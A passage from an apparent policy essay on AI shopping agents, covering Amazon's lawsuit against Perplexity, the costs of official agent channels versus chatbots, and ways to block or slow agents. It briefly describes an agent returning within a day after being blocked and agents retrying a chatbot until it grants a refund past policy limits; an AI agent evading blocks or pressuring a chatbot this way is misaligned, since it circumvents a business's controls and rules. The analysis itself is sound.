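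Perplexity bases its case on choice and competition, accusing Amazon of trying to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with adverts (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Amazon does have a stake in the outcome because it has its own shopping tools, including the assistant Rufus and "Buy For Me", which shops across brands (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). The appeals court accepted part of Perplexity's argument, writing in a passage quoted by MediaPost that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

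Perplexity also had support from outside the AI industry. Mozilla, which has an interest in what the law allows browsers to do, signed EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

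Amazon's complaint about personalisation is weaker than its complaints about security. It told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products without taking their history into account. But a customer who sends an agent has chosen not to browse those pages, and may prefer not to see the adverts.

One way to test a service's motives is to see what it offers an agent that identifies itself and asks for narrow permissions. A bank that lets such an agent read transactions but not move money is plausibly worried about losses. If a shop promotes its own agent and refuses all others on any terms, the argument that it wants to limit competition becomes much stronger.

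### When the chat window is the better deal

An agent's developer has little reason to use an official channel that costs more or does less than the chat window. Suppose Ana's agent needs six messages to get a delivery date from a carrier's chatbot, and running the agent's model for those messages costs the developer 12 cents. The official channel returns the date in one call, which costs the developer 2 cents to process. The carrier could charge up to 10 cents a call before the chat window became cheaper.

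The carrier might do better to charge nothing. At half a cent per answer, the rate in Vercel's incident, the six chatbot replies would cost it 3 cents. Looking up a date in a database needs no language model and costs almost nothing. The carrier therefore saves money each time an agent moves to the official channel, and it would lose those savings if a high price for simple questions kept agents on the chatbot.

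An official channel that supports too few tasks is a bigger problem than an expensive one. The plain-language interface that Yang and Hu tested supported 23 of 50 legitimate tasks, so an agent with any of the other 27 would have to give up or go to the website. A company could cover most requests with far fewer tasks, since many customers ask for the same few things, but it may prefer to offer tasks that bring in money. If a shop lets agents buy through the official channel but not cancel or complain, they will return to the chat window with the requests that the shop finds hardest to handle.

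Blocking agents from the interface built for people depends on recognising them, and Comet's return within a day suggests that a block may not last. Chan and colleagues would instead slow programs down on that interface. This works for an agent with 10,000 questions, but a delay of a few minutes hardly affects a user whose agent has only one.

Some agents will use the chat window even if the official channel is free and complete, because a chatbot may make exceptions. An official refund tool with a 30-day limit will reject every request on day 31, while a chatbot might grant the refund on the fourth attempt. At 12 cents per conversation, repeated attempts at a $50 refund are worth the money. The shop can remove this incentive by having the chatbot call the same refund tool, with the same limit and a single count of attempts across both channels. An honest customer who was in hospital on day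 30 would then need an employee who can overrule the tool, whichever channel the request came through.
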